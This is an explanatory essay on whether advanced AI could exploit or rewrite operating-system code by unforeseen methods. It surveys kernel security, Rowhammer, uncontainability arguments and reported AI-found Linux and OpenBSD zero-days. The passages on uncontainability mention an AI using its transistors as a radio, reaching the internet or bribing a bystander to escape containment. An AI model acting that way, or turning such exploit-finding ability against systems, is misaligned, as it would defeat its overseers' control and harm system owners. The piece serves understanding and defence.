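# Whether a capable AI could change operating-system code by methods no human programmer anticipated

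## What does it mean to change an operating system in ways no programmer anticipated?

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux or Android, is the software that runs a computer's hardware for its other programs. Its job, according to a textbook from MIT (2012), is "to share a computer among multiple programs" and to offer them more useful services than the bare hardware does. People wrote most of this code over decades. One claim about advanced AI is that a sufficiently capable system could find flaws in the code, exploit them, or rewrite the code, by methods its human programmers never foresaw.

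The idea that an AI could change an operating system in ways no programmer anticipated is no longer purely speculative. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unreported flaws and "develop new ways to exploit them", even where defences are strong and no human directs the work. Whether this counts as something no programmer anticipated depends on which of several quite different meanings the phrase has.

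### The kernel, and who may tell it what to do

The core of an operating system is the kernel, which controls memory, devices and permissions for every other program. If the computer were a hotel, programs would be the guests, memory would be the rooms, and the kernel would be the front desk. The front desk assigns rooms, encodes key cards, and keeps guests out of one another's rooms and the boiler room.

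Engineers call this separation isolation. It guards against accidents, such as a bug in one program overwriting another's memory, and against malice. The lecture notes for MIT's *OS design* (2025) assume that user programs are actively trying to break out and that the kernel's own code is trustworthy.

The processor helps to enforce the arrangement by running in two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where instructions that access devices or change the map of which memory belongs to which program don't work. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, which allows them. To open a file, a program makes a system call, using a special instruction that switches the processor into supervisor mode and starts the kernel's code at a fixed entry point. That code then grants or refuses the request.

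The kernel checks an ordinary account's requests against that account's rights. But programs run by root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Root therefore has full control of the machine, and so does anyone who can pass for root.

Most kernels are written in C, a programming language from the early 1970s. *The benefits and costs of writing a POSIX kernel in a high-level language* (Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris, 2018) lists Linux, macOS and Windows among them. One reason is historical. C was developed alongside Unix, on which Linux is modelled. In *The Development of the C Language*, Ritchie (1993) recalled an early Unix machine with 24K bytes of memory, half of which went to the operating system. Type safety (automatic checks that code treats each piece of data as the kind of thing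 it is) "did not seem as important then". The other reason is speed. C lets programmers directly control which memory address to read, when to reserve space and when to give it back. Cutler and colleagues wrote a kernel in Go, a language that handles memory automatically, and compared near-identical stretches of code in the two languages. The Go version ran 5% to 15% slower.

That control also makes memory-safety flaws possible. These are errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. For example, a program may write past the end of its assigned memory, or keep using memory after releasing it. Cutler and colleagues counted at least 50 Linux kernel vulnerabilities of these two kinds reported in 2017 alone. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends, as the most comprehensive remedy, languages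 that rule out such errors. The kernel now supports one of these languages, Rust, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Programming Language* page, but doesn't contain much Rust yet. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk counted about 114,000 lines of Rust in June 2026, compared with 28 million lines of C.

The Linux kernel source came to 43.2 million lines, of which about 32.4 million are code and the rest mostly comments and blank lines. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported that it had doubled in the decade before early 2025. At 50 lines to the page, the code would fill some 650,000 pages, and nobody has read it all.

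The line count somewhat overstates the difficulty. Most of the growth comes from drivers, which operate particular hardware, and much of that code never runs on a machine that lacks the hardware. AMD's graphics driver accounts for 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated. But Linux is a single program with nothing isolating its parts from one another, so a mistake in a driver can expose everything else in the kernel. The number of possible routes through a program also grows faster than its line count. Thirty independent yes-or-no choices in a row allow more than a billion routes, and the kernel has millions of choices.

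### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose the hotel's desk forgets to cancel key cards at checkout. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break the system's security. It is a zero-day while the people responsible for the desk don't know about it, since no fix exists yet. It also belongs to a vulnerability class, a group of flaws that share the same kind of mistake, which here is letting cards work after the guest's stay has ended. Programmers call the equivalent in C a use-after-free, where code keeps using memory that it has already given back.

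Suppose a former guest finds that his expired card still opens a room where the manager now keeps the master keys, and he takes them. His plan is an exploit, a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. It is called a local privilege escalation because he started as a guest, the equivalent of an ordinary account, and gained the master keys, the equivalent of root. Keeping an expired card until something valuable moves into the room would work in any hotel with the same kind of fault, and security researchers call a reusable trick like this an exploitation technique.

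The hotel could have found the flaw first, for example by fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. The hotel would run thousands of random check-ins, room swaps and departures and wait for an alarm to go off. Once the flaw is public, it gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A separate catalogue, the CWE, lists types of mistake, whereas a CVE number belongs to one flaw in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry explains.

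A plausible patch makes the observed failure disappear, whether or not it removes the cause. In the hotel, moving the master keys to another room would be a plausible patch. Cancelling every card at checkout, without locking out guests who are still staying, would be a correct patch because it removes the cause and breaks nothing else. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns against fixes that only "patch the exploit", because other routes to the same flaw stay open. The strongest assurance available is formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that code meets a stated specification. For the hotel, it would be a proof that no sequence of bookings can leave two parties holding working cards to one room.

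An AI agent can take on any of these jobs. It is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, including code) that works in a loop: it reads files, runs tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. In CSET's account, an agent can study a piece of software, write the scaffolding that a fuzzer needs, run the fuzzer, interpret the crashes, and propose a fix. The loop lets an agent test ideas that a model answering from memory could only guess might work.

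### Two meanings of "change"

An AI "changing operating-system code" can refer to two activities that are often conflated. One is rewriting the source code, the text that programmers edit and other software turns into a running kernel. The other is making a running kernel behave in a way its programmers did not intend, which can be done without changing the source. The first is like rewriting the manual for a hotel's front desk. The second is like finding a series of requests that leads a clerk to hand over the master key while following the existing manual exactly.

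The idea of unintended behaviour sounds vague, but a paper from 2017 makes it precise. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, with its list of permitted states and permitted moves between them. The program is an attempt to imitate that intended machine on a general-purpose processor, which has vastly more states available. Dullien sorts the processor's possible states into three sets that do not overlap:

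Q = Q(sane) ∪ Q(transitory) ∪ Q(weird)

Sane states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states occur briefly between sane states. Weird states are all the rest, and they have no meaning in the programmer's design. A vulnerability is a way of getting the processor into a weird state. The program's ordinary operations then keep running, but on a state they were never meant to handle, and each further input works like an instruction to an accidental computer, which Dullien calls the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

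Any ordinary vulnerability is unanticipated by the people who wrote the code, since they would presumably have fixed it if they had foreseen it. The *CWE Glossary*, from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue of software weaknesses, defines "unexpected" as "violating the assumptions of the developer or operator". Dullien observes that a single vulnerability probably admits infinitely many different exploits, so almost any particular exploit will be one that nobody had written down. On either reading of "unanticipated", the claim that an AI could change operating-system code by such methods is true but not very interesting, because competent human attackers do so regularly.

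The interesting version of the claim is that no human expert anywhere had the method in mind. That is much harder to establish, partly because exploit writers often don't publish. Dullien describes folklore among them that outsiders keep reinventing. One example is return-oriented programming, a technique that strings together fragments of a program's own code. By Dullien's account, academic research on it began in earnest only with its "re-invention and popularization". So even if a literature search shows that nobody had described a technique, someone may still have known it.

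### Three claims to test, and four grades of novelty

It helps to break the claim into parts that someone could check.

1. AI can find flaws that people missed. The evidence would be vulnerabilities that maintainers confirm, preferably in code that experts had examined for years.
2. AI can exploit flaws by techniques nobody had described. Here the evidence has to include a comparison with what was already public, as well as a working exploit.
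3. AI can produce operating-system code that people would not have designed. Passing the tests isn't enough for this one, because a faithful translation of a human design would pass them too.

Success at one does not imply success at the others. An agent could find thousands of old mistakes using only textbook methods, or exploit flaws brilliantly but write unoriginal code. Cutler and colleagues' Go kernel illustrates the kind of novelty the claim about code requires. They describe the kernel, which is nearly 28,000 lines of Go, as conventional in most respects, with one novel mechanism. An analysis of the source code works out in advance how much memory each system call might need, and the call waits until it can reserve that much.

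Existing industry tests address only part of this question. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model could meet the first condition using only familiar techniques, because only the flaw has to be unknown. The second requires novelty but doesn't specify how much. Neither condition covers writing better kernels.

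"How much" is the crux, and four grades of novelty give a rough scale:

1. A new instance of a known vulnerability class. Another hotel turns out not to cancel its cards.
2. A new combination of known steps. A guest uses an old card to reach a corridor, and there finds an unlocked office and a familiar way to fool the desk.
3. A new technique. Someone works out a general way of turning dead cards into master keys that no one had described.
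4. A new class. Someone discovers a kind of mistake that nobody had thought of as a mistake, say that the lifts give away which rooms are empty.

CSET puts most of the security issues found each year in the lowest grade and calls new classes uncommon. Combinations are common enough that MITRE has names for them. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next, as when a number grows too large for the space that stores it and the program then reserves too little memory. In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at once, and fixing any one of them removes most of the danger. Combinations can still be significantly novel. CSET describes exploits as usually consisting of reusable parts, and a long enough sequence of ordinary parts can put a system in a state its designers never considered.

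Whether something is new depends on how abstractly one describes it. MITRE sorts mistakes into levels, from "pillars" as broad as "incorrect calculation" down to variants tied to one feature of one language. Nearly every flaw fits a known pillar, even though a great many are new as variants. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the level beforehand. For vulnerability classes, the sensible choice is an intermediate level, specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake.

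### Unforeseen is not the same as incomprehensible

Past surprises in computer security mostly suggest that people can understand a method they failed to anticipate. Dullien lists cases, including flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, in which much of the field was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with a particular memory error, until working exploits proved otherwise. Predicting that an error can't be exploited is hard because it means ruling out every possible program for a computer that no one has ever programmed. Following one program that already exists is far easier, because an engineer can replay the exploit, pause after each input and look at what changed in memory.

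Rewritten source code is the kind of change that engineers might fail to understand, mainly because of its size. An exploit has to end by breaking a specific rule, so an engineer knows what to look for. In a new kernel of several million lines, there is no single broken rule to find. A reviewer could understand every page and still be unable to vouch for the whole kernel.

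## Why expect a more capable mind to find methods people cannot foresee?

The usual case for expecting unforeseen methods from an advanced AI is a general argument about how much one mind can know of another's options, rather than an argument from a particular flaw or operating system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the idea in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there.

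### Chess, tic-tac-toe and the air conditioner

A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, so the program is uncontainable there. It is easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't tip the board over. Whether an agent is containable therefore depends on who is watching and where the contest takes place, as well as on how clever the agent is.

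A chess novice cannot predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, because anyone who could do so would be able to play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns it into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

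Yampolskiy accepts that, despite the proof, people could still predict such a system better than chance and may be able to predict the outcome without knowing the steps. The proof also works only where being smarter leads to different choices, and in some domains it doesn't. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. Yudkowsky warns that even this game takes place inside the real world, where a machine that could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and bribe a bystander would have options beyond the legal moves.

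Much depends on the domain. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, gives two conditions for calling a domain rich. The first is that people can't search all of its best strategies, because there are too many and they follow no regular pattern. The second is that people can't easily use what they know of its workings to rule out an event or show that a goal is unreachable. The entry describes a spectrum from tic-tac-toe, treated as pure logic, through chess, Go, the human brain and the internet to the real world.

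A modern kernel, with its millions of yes-or-no choices, clearly meets the condition about size. Whether it meets the condition about bounds is less clear. A kernel is text that runs on a machine with a published manual, so engineers can in principle prove that certain things never happen, but nobody has such a proof for all of Linux or Windows. An operating system is probably richer than Go and much less rich than human psychology.

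Yudkowsky also calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win with options that people didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand if they saw them in advance. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might well have understood a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone had shown them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running it or explaining it, they wouldn't have recognised it as a solution, because they didn't know the facts that make it work, such as that a gas cools as it expands.

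The strong form concerns only what people can understand in advance. Someone from the 11th century who felt the cold air and heard an explanation could presumably follow it. This fits what usually happens in computer security, where engineers understand an exploit once they can replay it. The strong form is mainly a problem for defences that rely on a reviewer spotting a dangerous plan before it runs.

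*Strong uncontainability*, from the same body of work, concedes that no agent could have the strong form of this advantage in every domain, and tic-tac-toe is again the exception. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting it in some domains. One is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and past discoveries in them have often been surprising. The other is that people in the 10th century couldn't have contained people from the 20th, although both were the same species, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

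The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the 20th century's advantage came from centuries of accumulated experiments, not better brains. An AI would likewise have to get its extra facts from somewhere, but this is much easier in software than in physics. Anyone can run a copy of Linux on a spare machine, try something, look at the result, and start again from the same state a moment later.

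### Searches that found what engineers had not

Automatic searches produced designs that surprised engineers long before modern AI. One strange example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to configure a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells, no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times as long. The cells therefore had no obvious way to time the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

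The search started from 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how far apart its average outputs were for the two frequencies. The best configuration passed unchanged to the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents picked with a bias towards high scores, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. None of the original 50 could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

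Thompson then froze cells to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers avoid such effects by treating every gate as either 0 or 1 and restricting how parts interact, because otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The genetic algorithm didn't need those equations because it scored only the physical chip's behaviour.

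The circuit worked perfectly only across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip, the design that had been best scored about 7% worse. But another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance. An attack that depended on the quirks of one piece of hardware might also work less well on another.

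Searches over software have produced surprises without relying on unplanned physical effects. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions to compute a given function. It tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, running each on a few test inputs and discarding it at the first wrong answer. It could test 50,000 sequences a second. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, says the program works by "sheer dumb luck".

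One of Massalin's examples is the function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A compiler (software that translates source code into machine instructions) needed nine instructions for it. Massalin reckoned that most programmers would use eight and that clever ones could manage six. The search found four, with no comparisons and no branches:

1. Add the number to itself. This pushes its sign into the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows.
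2. Take a second storage slot and subtract it from itself, then subtract the carry as well. The slot now holds −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first number. This sets the carry to 1 unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second slot and add the carry. A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1.

The processor's manual listed every one of these instructions, so the program is a new combination of known steps. It is also easy to check, and Massalin inspected the search's results by hand. The method was limited to short programs because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Finding programs of 12 instructions took several hours on the computers of the time.

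Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, reached longer programs by giving up on trying everything. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and gives each rewrite R a cost by comparing it with the original, or target, T:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The first term measures how far the rewrite's outputs are from the original's, and is zero when they match. The second estimates how long the rewrite takes to run. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers their sum. It keeps a change that raises the sum by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. It therefore keeps a change that raises the sum by 10 about 37% of the time. Accepting some bad changes stops the search from getting stuck on a mediocre program that no single change can improve.

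STOKE's best result was for a multiplication routine in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The new version had 11 instructions. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the code from a standard compiler at full optimisation, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The compiler split one large multiplication into four smaller ones and combined the results, whereas STOKE's version did it with a single instruction. A theorem prover then confirmed that the new routine was equivalent to the original. (AlphaDev, from Google DeepMind, has since used machine learning on short routines of this kind.)

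On three small puzzles, STOKE couldn't build a correct program from scratch because a worthless program scored almost perfectly. One puzzle was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always contains exactly one 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets every bit right except one, and STOKE couldn't get from there to the solution by gradual improvement. Thompson's earlier experiments had failed for much the same reason, because he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold.

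Blind search does well when a half-right attempt scores better than a wrong one. Attacks on an operating system often don't give that feedback, because a sequence missing one step may have no visible effect. An attacker who understands why each step is needed can plan the whole sequence without it. This seems to me the best reason to expect that greater ability, and not just more searching, would reveal new methods, but neither Thompson's circuit nor the superoptimizers demonstrate it.

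### Rowhammer: an assumption that all software shared

The closest match to the air conditioner in real computing is Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips. All software relies on the assumption that using one memory address does not change data stored at another. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that this was false for the ordinary memory chips then on sale. These chips store data as electrical charge in rows of tiny cells. As manufacturers made the cells smaller and packed them closer together, the cells became harder to keep from disturbing one another. Very heavy use of one row could drain charge from the rows beside it and flip bits there from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

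*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a summary of the work, reports tests of 129 memory modules made by three major manufacturers between 2008 and 2014. The fault caused errors in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The earliest affected module dated from 2010. Ordinary factory testing was unlikely to reveal the fault, because a test that caught every such error could take days or weeks.

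The fault was serious for operating systems because the kernel can't keep programs isolated if one can alter another's data while using only its own addresses. Kim and colleagues warned that attackers could exploit the fault, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, later built an attack that took over a whole system. In a retrospective also titled *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim describe the fault as perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

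Rowhammer belongs at the top of the scale of novelty because it was a new class of mistake. It also fits the strong form of uncontainability quite well. In 2012, a careful reviewer could have read every line of a program that exploited the fault and found only permitted reads of the program's own memory. Without knowing how the chips behaved, the reviewer would have had no reason to object. Even a mathematical proof about the kernel's code wouldn't have helped if it assumed, as such proofs normally do, that the memory worked.

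Yet people found row hammer, explained it and proposed a remedy. Kim and colleagues suggested that the hardware should occasionally, at random, refresh the rows next to one in use, and they measured an average slowdown of 0.20% across 29 benchmarks. They claimed only to be the first in the academic literature. Their references include patent applications on "row hammer" from January 2014, some months before their paper appeared, so at least a few engineers in industry already knew about it.

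### A method has to exist before anyone can find it

The argument from uncontainability has a gap. Even if people can't predict what method an agent would use, the agent may not have one that works. A novice can't predict Deep Blue's next move, but if Deep Blue has only its king left, the novice can still be sure that it can't win.

Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves but could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Predicting that a far more capable AI would get into an operating system, without knowing how, requires evidence about the operating system as well as the AI's intelligence. There is plenty of that evidence at present, since researchers keep finding serious flaws in every major kernel. If engineers ever removed all the flaws from a system, even the cleverest attacker would have to go around the code, through the hardware or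 the people who run the system.

People can sometimes rule out a method in a well-understood domain even if they can't match the agent's intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, which is understood well enough that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. It is unclear how much of an operating system people understand that well. Rowhammer is a reason for modesty, because before 2014 most programmers would have taken for granted that accessing one memory address could not change the contents of another.

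Surprise is also poor evidence of superior intelligence. Yudkowsky himself notes that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, by exploring a part of the search space that people find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Thompson's genetic algorithm and the superoptimizers do, since none of them understood circuits or code. The examples are also a selected sample, because researchers rarely write papers about searches that found nothing remarkable.

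If simple searches can find methods that engineers missed, an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do the same, which makes the claim about unforeseen methods easier to satisfy. But the precedents don't show that there are more methods that only a superior mind could find. People discovered Rowhammer, the most dramatic of these precedents. It shows that an assumption can keep people from noticing a method for years, but it doesn't show whether an AI would find such methods sooner, or find more of them, than people do.

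### Steering without full prediction

Another objection is that some problems have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, bases this objection on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present ruins any forecast beyond a certain point. For example, after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better instruments and faster computers extend the forecast a little, but no measurement is perfectly precise, and Heninger and Johnson argue that even uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow to a visible size surprisingly fast. They suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

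Their claim is limited. They accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can, even where it couldn't predict the details.

Commenters on the essay replied that acting on the world doesn't require predicting all of it. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they have ways of coping with whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in regions where the flippers can control it and avoids the chaotic ones. An AI could similarly choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable.

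The reply is convincing within its scope, but another commenter pointed out that steering usually takes continuous contact. A system that frequently checks and corrects itself can undo a small push from outside. One that bases its decisions on good randomness is even harder to steer. Operating systems already use randomness this way, by loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker can't know in advance where anything is.

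Chaos does little to limit attacks on the kernel's code. Engineers design digital hardware to suppress small electrical variations before they can grow, so the same input to a machine in the same state normally gives the same result. An attacker can therefore rehearse on a copy. Unpredictability matters more when success depends on precise timing, the condition of one chip, or what a person does next. Even then, an attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable forecast. A method with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts, provided nobody notices the failures and stops the attacker.

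## Can AI find operating-system flaws that people missed?

AI systems have found many operating-system flaws that people had missed, including a few that had survived more than twenty years of expert review. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system when a user told it to. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run over part of the Linux kernel that produced root exploits for 948 distinct flaws. The remaining disputes are about how many of these findings are real and serious, and how much anyone outside the companies can check.

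### How an agent's search differs from fuzzing

A fuzzer doesn't need to understand the program it tests, but it finds a flaw only when one of its inputs happens to set it off. An AI agent begins with the code. In the setup that Carlini and colleagues used, a search went roughly like this:

1. The agent received a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, along with a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability.
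2. It read the code and formed a hypothesis, for instance that two parts of the program disagreed about how long a message could be.
3. It ran the program to test the hypothesis, and went back to reading if the test failed.
4. It reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input that demonstrated the flaw.
5. Another agent read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth a maintainer's time.

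At the hotel, an agent would read the staff manual instead of staging random check-ins. It would notice that the manual never tells anyone to cancel old key cards, then book a room and check out to see whether the card still worked.

The difference matters most for flaws that show up only under rare conditions. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a 32-bit number takes one particular value. A random guess would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but anyone who reads the line of code that tests the number can see which value to try. Modern fuzzers do better than random guessing because they detect when an input reaches code that earlier inputs didn't, then build on that input. But, as with STOKE, this helps only if inputs closer to triggering the flaw produce detectably different results from inputs that are no closer.

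FFmpeg, a library that much of the internet uses to process video, contained a flaw of this kind for 16 years. The code reserved one number to mean "nothing here", but a counter elsewhere could in principle reach the same number, although it never does with real videos. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw before Mythos Preview found it, but they doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit.

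Fuzzing's great advantage is that a crash is strong evidence of a flaw, whereas a language model can write a fluent, detailed report about a flaw that doesn't exist. This happened often in 2025, though the frequency depends on the model and on whether it can test its ideas.

### One true report among fifty

That year the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured how reliably OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw in the Linux kernel. He already knew the correct answer, because he had found the flaw, a use-after-free, by hand while auditing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files with other machines over a network.

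Heelan sent o3 about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the minimum a person would have to read to understand the flaw. He told the model what kind of mistake to look for, explained what the software did, and asked it to report nothing rather than a false alarm. He had no evidence that this last request helped, and compared his instructions to "saying a prayer". The model had no tools and couldn't run the code.

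In 100 attempts, o3 found the flaw 8 times. It wrongly concluded 66 times that the code was fine, and Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found the flaw 3 times in 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

An 8% hit rate is still useful because attempts are easy to repeat. If they were independent, 36 attempts would have given about a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also have produced about ten false alarms and three true reports, and a person would have had to tell them apart.

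Heelan then tried a harder version, with about 12,000 lines covering every command the file server accepts. The hit rate on the known flaw dropped to 1 in 100, but another report described a different use-after-free that he hadn't known about. It could occur when two connections shared one login session and one logged off while the other was still working. In hotel terms, one member of a couple checks out while the other is ordering room service, and the hotel gives the room away mid-order. Finding the flaw requires reasoning about what both connections are doing at the same time. As far as Heelan knew, this was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw of that kind. Linux developers merged a fix, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

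Heelan also learned from the new report that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because it ignored the possibility of a second connection. When he went back through o3's earlier reports, he found that some contained the same mistake, but others accounted for the second connection that he, an expert on this exact code, had overlooked. Those reports had been hard to spot among the false alarms. Heelan estimated that there was about 1 useful report for every 50 useless ones.

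The AI helped an expert who did much of the work. Heelan chose the file server, selected the code, named the type of flaw and recognised the one good report.

### A Linux flaw from 2003

Within a year or so the expert had much less to do. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic and the first author of the Mythos Preview report, told a security conference in 2026 that he had found several flaws in Linux that someone could exploit over a network. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of the talk, he did little more than point Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at one kernel source file after another and ask for the most serious flaw. He didn't specify a type of mistake or pick out a promising subsystem.

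The oldest flaw was in the kernel's support for NFS, another system for sharing files. In 2003 a programmer set aside a fixed amount of memory for replies and noted that it was big enough for the largest reply the code then had to store. Support for locking files was planned for later. A reply refusing to lock a file needed more than nine times the space, and the kernel wrote the excess over whatever came next in memory. Someone on the network could therefore overwrite part of the kernel's memory with data of their choosing.

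People could easily miss this because the programmer's reasoning was correct for the messages the note covered, and a reviewer checking the later locking code would have had no particular reason to reread the note. An agent that looks at every file afresh would check the code even though it had worked for two decades.

Carlini, a well-known security researcher, said of remotely exploitable flaws of this type, "I have never found one of these in my life before." With the models, he found several. When the account was written, its author could trace five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported to the maintainers. Carlini had several hundred more crashes that he hadn't reported, because he hadn't had time to check whether they were real and didn't want to send the maintainers junk.

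Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, which was then less than two months old. When he repeated the exercise with Anthropic models from six and eight months earlier, they found only a small fraction as many flaws. Since the method was simple and stayed the same, most of the improvement presumably came from the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders fix important software before models of similar ability became widely available.

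The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over the network could have used the flaw to crash it. A crash was possible only if one number was both below one limit and above another. A value far outside the expected range could meet these seemingly contradictory conditions because computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large.

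The flaw depended on an earlier missing check that was harmless on its own, so it counts as a combination of known steps on the scale of novelty. A human expert could have found it, but no one reported it for 27 years.

About a thousand runs over OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of the discovery should therefore include a share of the whole search. Even so, $20,000 is a small sum for searching an operating system whose developers prioritize security above almost everything else.

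Anthropic also compared its models under identical conditions. It ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level severity scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and a single crash at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The test separates the effect of a better model from that of a better search procedure, though most of these programs aren't operating systems.

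Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find operating-system flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any sufficiently capable model should be able to find such flaws, even if its developer had no interest in security.

Memory-safe languages still leave some places where an AI agent can look for memory-safety flaws. Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor (software that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart) written in such a language. These languages let programmers switch off the automatic checks where they have to, as they must in code that directly controls hardware, and the flaw was in a section where the checks were off. The model didn't manage to build a working exploit from it, so the result is only weak evidence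 of danger.

Carlini and colleagues prefer to test ability with zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, because a model may remember the answer to a benchmark question. A flaw that nobody has reported can't have a published answer. This is a good argument, although someone else may have found the flaw without telling the maintainers.

### What outsiders could check

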